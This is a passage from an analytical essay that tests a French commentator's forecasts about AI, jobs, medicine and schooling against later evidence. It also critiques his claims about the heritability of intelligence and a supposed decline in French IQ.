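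He reasoned that AI was good at narrow tasks with a lot of data, such as reading scans, and that a general practitioner needs memory and breadth, which only a later generation of AI would have. This was sensible at the time, but language models quickly acquired breadth, before general-purpose models could read difficult scans well.

Microsoft tested roughly the skill that Alexandre had reserved for people. In a study published in *Science* and described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Microsoft was testing its own product, and a simulated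 patient can't be frightened or leave out the important symptom. Generalists would also normally consult a specialist about a baffling case. Still, these gaps are large enough to show that Alexandre underestimated AI when he forecast that it could not compete with general practitioners before 2030.

His forecasts about doctors' daily work look much weaker. In the 2017 book, according to Picard, he predicted that doctors in 2030 would do the job of a present-day nurse, while software designers would hold the medical and ethical power. In the 2018 interview he moved the date to 2040 and blamed the state as much as AI. He said that France, by ending its cap on medical student numbers, would produce poorly paid doctors earning twice the minimum wage. He would have preferred about 50,000 highly trained doctors, each running a team of around ten. The 2040 forecast is mostly about pay and training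 policy, so a diagnostic benchmark can't settle it.

Alexandre expected cheap transparent aligners to put orthodontists out of work, and his timetable gives them about three more years. SmileDirectClub, an American company that sold aligners by post without visits to an orthodontist, tried something similar and shut down in December 2023. One failed company doesn't refute him, but his forecast will probably prove wrong.

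### Jobs and the social crisis

Alexandre's forecasts about programming have fared best. He made them in November 2016, when many people were recommending that every child learn to code. He approved of teaching some general knowledge of coding but thought AI would beat average programmers within fifteen years. That took about ten years. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), and its engineers were already far better than average. His stricter deadline of 2025 for "mediocre" coding was too early, if he meant that mediocre programmers would be out of work.

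In L'Obs, Alexandre listed four occupations he considered doomed but did not say when they would disappear. The four jobs differ a great deal. For example, French notaries are public officers with a legal monopoly on authenticating property sales, a protection call-centre workers lack. Even if AI drafted every deed in the country, parliament would still have to abolish the notary's profession.

Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours. They covered eleven exposed occupations, including customer support, journalism and legal work, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%. In the United States, however, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers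 aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as customer service and software development. Employment among older workers in the same occupations did not fall. Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners before dismissing anyone, which is a bad sign for the students Alexandre worries about.

Both groups studied the effects of much weaker systems than today's, and employment records will take time to reflect the newer ones. The effects may also appear later in France than in other countries. INSEE, the national statistics office, found that only 10% of French companies with ten or more employees used any AI in 2024.

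According to the study that Marie-Claire Carrère-Gée presented at the Senate hearing, fewer than 10% of French jobs were under threat, and half of all jobs would change substantially. The Assemblée nationale's record lists the most vulnerable as mainly low-skilled workers, including cleaners, labourers, gardeners and cashiers. Alexandre expected software to matter more than robots, and he was right about who would be exposed. He told Miailhe that robots would take many years to replace a cleaner, and they have not done so yet.

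Carrère-Gée was better on speed. She pointed out that supermarkets had known for years how to automate their checkouts and still hadn't finished, because profitability and social choices also determine how fast a technology spreads. Her study gave no deadline, so it can't be judged right or wrong either, but her view of speed and Alexandre's view of exposure would together have been a good guide for planning the following decade.

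In the 2023 essay, Alexandre expected the social crisis as soon as ChatGPT-5 spread. OpenAI released GPT-5 to all ChatGPT users, including free ones, in August 2025. A wave of protest followed in France the next month under the slogan "Bloquons tout" ("Let's block everything"), but the protesters were angry about budget cuts. INSEE put unemployment at 7.7% that quarter, compared with more than 9% when Alexandre spoke at the Senate. In November 2026, he was still describing AI as beginning to disrupt people's occupations.

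## Is school obsolete, and is human intelligence declining?

Alexandre's forecasts about jobs led him to give advice about education. In 2017 he wanted schools to prepare children for AI, but by 2025 he was advising young people to stop studying.

### From reforming schools to leaving university

According to Picard, Alexandre called school an obsolete technology in the 2017 book because "everything happens before birth". He wrote that DNA determines at least 50% of our intelligence, with family and school determining the rest.

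Alexandre did not want to close the schools. In Technologist's *We'll be thankful for all the progress in healthcare*, an interview about the book, he said they should use neuroscience and even DNA analysis to tailor teaching to each pupil. He complained to Bloëdt (2018), in *La gestion des inégalités intellectuelles*, that breast cancer research must have received nearly 100 billion dollars since 1960, while research on teaching had received very little. He hoped that research on teaching would one day overcome genetic limits on learning, as medicine had already overcome many limits on health.

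In 2023 Alexandre added dates to his predictions about school. The contents list of that year's edition of his book places the "first metamorphosis" of school in 2025–2040 and a "transhumanist school" in 2040–2060. The part on the first period covers hyper-personalised teaching and whether ChatGPT will eliminate the classroom. In his essay for Revue Politique et Parlementaire, he said that education would become a "branch of medicine" from 2040 and that doctors of neuroscience would replace educators. In a heading in the essay, he said the school of 2050 would have to make every child as intelligent as ChatGPT, without specifying which version, but in the book he set that goal for the school of 2060.

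Alexandre had stopped waiting for schools to change by the time he and Babeau wrote *Ne faites plus d'études*, which advises young people to teach themselves. It also calls for a "choreographic mastery" of AI systems, which seems to mean directing several at once. Alexandre told de Pape that if he were 18 he would found a start-up immediately. He also said universities had admitted young people who were not clever or brave enough to be there.

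Those young people would presumably find it hardest to teach themselves. Alexandre made nearly the same point to Bloëdt in 2018, when he said that retraining every seven years was fun for an elite that devours textbooks but "completely panic-inducing" for people of more modest ability. His remark is still one of the better objections to his 2025 advice.

He has since softened his tone. In Atlantico's *L'IA peut-elle sauver l'école, les profs et les élèves* (November 2026), he declined to set school against AI. He called AI the best teacher in the world, provided that adults demand more of pupils.

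| Source and date | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picard, on the 2017 book | The minimum IQ needed to compete with AI rises considerably | From the 2030s | Nobody can measure that minimum | Too vague to judge |
| Alexandre, 2023 | School goes through its first metamorphosis | 2040 | Most students use AI, but classrooms remain | Too vague to judge |
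| Revue Politique et Parlementaire, 2023 | Education becomes a branch of medicine | From 2040 | It has not | Not yet due |
| Revue Politique et Parlementaire, 2023 | The welfare state is based on neurotechnology | 2050 | It is not | Not yet due |
| Chudeau and Calvez, 2026 | Schools that rely mainly on AI tutors stay marginal | None | They are marginal | Too vague to judge |

### What a heritability of 50% means

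Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. Alexandre wrongly treats it as a measure of how much of "our intelligence" DNA determines.

In the simplest model, where genes and environment add up independently, heritability is the genetic variance divided by the total variance. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so its total variance is 225. If heritability is 50%, a variance of 112.5 would remain even if everyone in France had the same genes. Their scores would then have a standard deviation of the square root of that, or about 10.6 points. This is still a lot of variation, though some of it comes from chance, illness and errors in the test, which schools can't do much about.

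Heritability also doesn't measure what school does for everyone. Alexandre writes that 64% of our differences in reading ability are genetic in origin, and concludes that family and school have little influence. But in a country with no schools, hardly anyone would be able to read, whatever their genes. If the government then gave every child equally good lessons, nearly all of them would learn to read, and this success would make heritability high, because genes would account for most of the differences that remained.

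Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob measured the effect of schooling in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), a meta-analysis of 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. Some of the underlying studies compared people before and after a change in the school-leaving age, or children born on either side of the cut-off date for starting school. Others compared people who had the same early test scores but then studied for different lengths of time. An extra year of education raised IQ by roughly one to five points, depending on the method. The gains may be in particular skills more than in general ability, and a five-point gain from one year does not imply a sixty-point gain from twelve. But even a gain of one point a year means that IQ is not entirely fixed at birth.

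Evidence from French adoptions also counts against Alexandre's view that the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu was wrong to stress family background. Duyme, Dumaret and Tomkiewicz, in *How can we boost IQs of "dull children"?* (1999), followed 65 neglected or abused children adopted between the ages of four and six. Their average IQ before adoption was about 77. By adolescence, those in poorer adoptive families had gained about 8 points and those in the best-off families nearly 20. The tendency of children selected for low scores to score higher when retested doesn't explain why the gain was so much larger in richer homes.

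French scientists disagree about the genetics too. In April 2018 a group of researchers published a statement in *Le Monde* against genetic claims about intelligence, and Franck Ramus, a cognitive scientist whom Alexandre quotes with approval, replied to it. But even if Alexandre's 50% figure is correct, it doesn't follow that school is obsolete.

His better argument is that schools do little to close the gaps between children. France halved the size of first-year primary classes in its most disadvantaged areas. Alexandre reports that pupils gained 0.08 standard deviations in French and 0.13 in mathematics, and that the share in very great difficulty fell from 40% to 37% in French and to 34% in mathematics. Those are small gains for an expensive policy. However, the comparison group was also at school, in larger classes, so the figures measure the benefit of smaller classes and don't show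 what would happen to these children without school.

### Did the French lose four IQ points?

People can fall behind AI without becoming less intelligent. Alexandre's forecast that competing with AI will take a higher IQ from the 2030s is about this relative decline. In the 2017 book he also claimed an absolute decline, which Picard gives as a four-point fall in the average French IQ between 1990 and 2009.

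The figure almost certainly comes from a 2015 paper by Edward Dutton and Richard Lynn. According to Thompson (2015), a psychologist who blogged about the paper, they relied on 79 people aged 30 to 63 who in 2008–2009 had taken both the 1999 version of a standard adult IQ test and its replacement. These people scored lower against the 1999 average than against the new one, which suggested that the average had dropped by 3.8 points in between. The period was therefore about ten years, so either Alexandre or his reviewer got the starting date wrong.

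Thompson thought the sample small but probably representative. The test is a bigger problem. Gonthier, Grégoire and Besançon (2021) reanalysed the same data in *No negative Flynn effect in France*. The Flynn effect is the rise in IQ scores in many countries during the twentieth century. They found a significant fall only on the parts of the test that depend on cultural knowledge, such as vocabulary and general information. They found the same pattern in a second sample, where performance on the other parts had stayed constant. On the five parts where scores had fallen, about a quarter of the questions had become harder for people of equal ability. For example, a question about someone who was famous in 1999 gets harder as people forget that person, even if they reason as well as before.

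So there is no good evidence for the four-point fall. Other countries may have had real declines. Dutton, van der Linden and Lynn (2016), in *The negative Flynn Effect*, found nine studies reporting falls in seven countries. An abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Flynn effect in reverse* puts Nordic losses after 1995 at 6.85 points when projected over thirty years. But the same abstract reports a steady American gain of 0.3 points a year up to 2014, and calls the evidence of losses among French adults weak.

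This claim is also in tension with the one about DNA. A population's genes change far too slowly to lower its average IQ by four points in a decade, so if the fall had been real, the cause would almost certainly have been environmental. Alexandre's other examples in the 2017 book are also environmental, and they contradict his claim that everything happens before birth. He says that regular cannabis use lowers IQ by eight points, and that installing latrines raises a population's IQ as surely as schooling does, because it protects children's brains from infectious disease.

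### Does using AI weaken thinking?

The French data end 13 years before ChatGPT came out, so they can't show what AI does to people's minds. That question now concerns nearly every student in French higher education: 92% had used AI for their studies, according to a January 2026 survey cited by Chudeau and Calvez. 75% did so at least once a week, and almost half said they would find it hard to do without.

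The most widely reported experiment is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT. They asked 54 adults to write essays over four months, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brain activity. François Félix summarises the results in his essay *(Dés)apprendre avec l'intelligence artificielle générative*. The ChatGPT group worked faster but showed weaker connections between brain regions. Minutes after finishing, 83% of them could not accurately recall what they had written, compared with about 10% of those who had worked unaided. In the last session, people who had lost access to ChatGPT did poorly, while those newly given it showed a burst of brain activity.

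That last session is the most interesting part of the experiment but also the least reliable, because only 18 people took part. Chudeau and Calvez add that the participants were adults, and that the researchers measured effects during use, not over the long term. Lower brain activity while a machine does the writing isn't a sign of damage, just as it isn't a sign of damage when a passenger concentrates less than a driver.

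Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested learning more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor version that gave hints and held back the answers, and the rest without AI. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI, despite their much higher practice scores.

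Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and did not finish significantly sooner. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than people who had it write the code. The study tested only what people learned in a single short session, not whether their general ability had suffered.

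*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reported that Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers in November 2026 and found only 52 studies able to test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. This is weak evidence that AI is the best teacher in the world. There is even less evidence that AI is making people less intelligent overall, because nobody has yet followed children who grew up with it into adulthood.

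### Could he have learned from ChatGPT without school?

In October 2025, while promoting *Ne faites plus d'études*, Alexandre told the radio station Europe 1 that ChatGPT was the best teacher he had ever had. Félix answers that Alexandre can learn from a chatbot because of the education he received without one. Alexandre has degrees in medicine, political science, business and administration, and he already knows how to compare a chatbot's answers with other information, judge them and pick out what he needs. A child who starts with the chatbot may never acquire those skills.

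The philosopher Olivier Rey made a similar point to the French parliamentary mission. The late philosopher Michel Serres had marvelled that Google could instantly find him any line of Virgil. Rey replied that Serres had acquired his taste for Virgil growing up without smartphones, and that someone who grew up with such tools would never use them that way.

Alexandre's best reply is the condition he set in Atlantico, that adults must demand more of pupils. A demanding AI tutor would be closer to the one in the Turkish experiment than to a chatbot that writes the essay. He could also point out that *Ne faites plus d'études* is aimed at people of about 18, who have already had at least a dozen years of school. Félix's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that school is obsolete than against the advice to skip university. But it still applies to that advice to some extent, because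 a first-year law student is no better able than a child to judge whether a chatbot's account of contract law is any good.

Governments disagree on when children should start using AI. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) that New York City had announced a ban on student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. The French education ministry allows pupils to use generative AI in class from about the age of 13. Céline Calvez, the mission's rapporteur, wants to lower that to about 11, because many younger pupils already use AI and schools could at least supervise them. There are few good studies, so both approaches are largely guesses.

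Calvez does not expect AI to replace teachers. She accepts that it could take over some of the work of passing on knowledge, but wants some lessons taught without it, just as some mathematics lessons are taught without calculators. Her report also cites Antoine Compagnon, a literary scholar, who called teaching one of the few human activities to have made no productivity gains since antiquity. Alexandre's complaint that school is still a craft is therefore reasonable, even though his argument from DNA fails.

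### Should young people stop studying?

Alexandre says that a diploma no longer brings a guaranteed return, and some graduates would agree. *Le déclassement des diplômés de master* (Bozonnet, 2024) describes people with master's degrees whose pay, job security or responsibilities fell well short of their expectations. But an 18-year-old deciding whether to study needs to know whether such graduates would have done better without the degree. The SNCS, a French researchers' union, quotes sociologists as saying that diplomas are "less and less sufficient but more and more necessary" (SNCS, 2026).

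The figures mostly support the union. In recent years, INSEE has put unemployment at roughly 5% among people with at least two years of higher education and roughly 13% among those with no qualification beyond the exam that French pupils take at about 15. Across the countries covered by the OECD's *Education at a Glance* (2025), graduates earn about 50% more than people who stopped at the end of secondary school. These gaps overstate the effect of a degree, because people who study for longer also tend to have other advantages. Still, it is wrong to say that diplomas have already lost their value.

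Alexandre's argument is about the future, and the fall in hiring of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI gives him some support. But his advice also requires employers to become more willing to hire young people without diplomas. If there are fewer junior jobs, employers may well rely more on diplomas to choose among the larger number of applicants for each job. Skill at directing AI systems could also become outdated quickly, perhaps faster than a degree, as the systems become able to direct themselves.

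Others share part of his diagnosis but propose different remedies. Thierry Coulhon, a former adviser to President Macron, told *Marianne* in *Tout le monde critique Parcoursup mais c'est le système universitaire qui est à bout de souffle* (2026) that it was unreasonable to send a whole age group to university. He would admit students only to courses where they have a chance of succeeding, particularly vocational ones, which he acknowledged cost more because students need closer supervision. Henriot (2026), writing in *Le Monde*, wants universities to award diplomas for what students can do rather than the hours they attend. Both proposals would give weaker students more help than advising them to teach themselves.

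Some American technology chiefs, including Elon Musk, Alex Karp and Peter Thiel, also tell young people to skip college, and some are building their own alternatives, according to Axios' *Tech's new pitch for college* (2026). David Deming, an economist and dean at Harvard, warned that companies have an interest in training people for something very specific, which may not help them elsewhere. The case for skipping college is stronger in the United States, where a degree can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, than in France, where public universities charge most undergraduates less than 200 euros a year. French students mainly give up time, and those who want to learn to direct AI systems or start a company can begin while enrolled.
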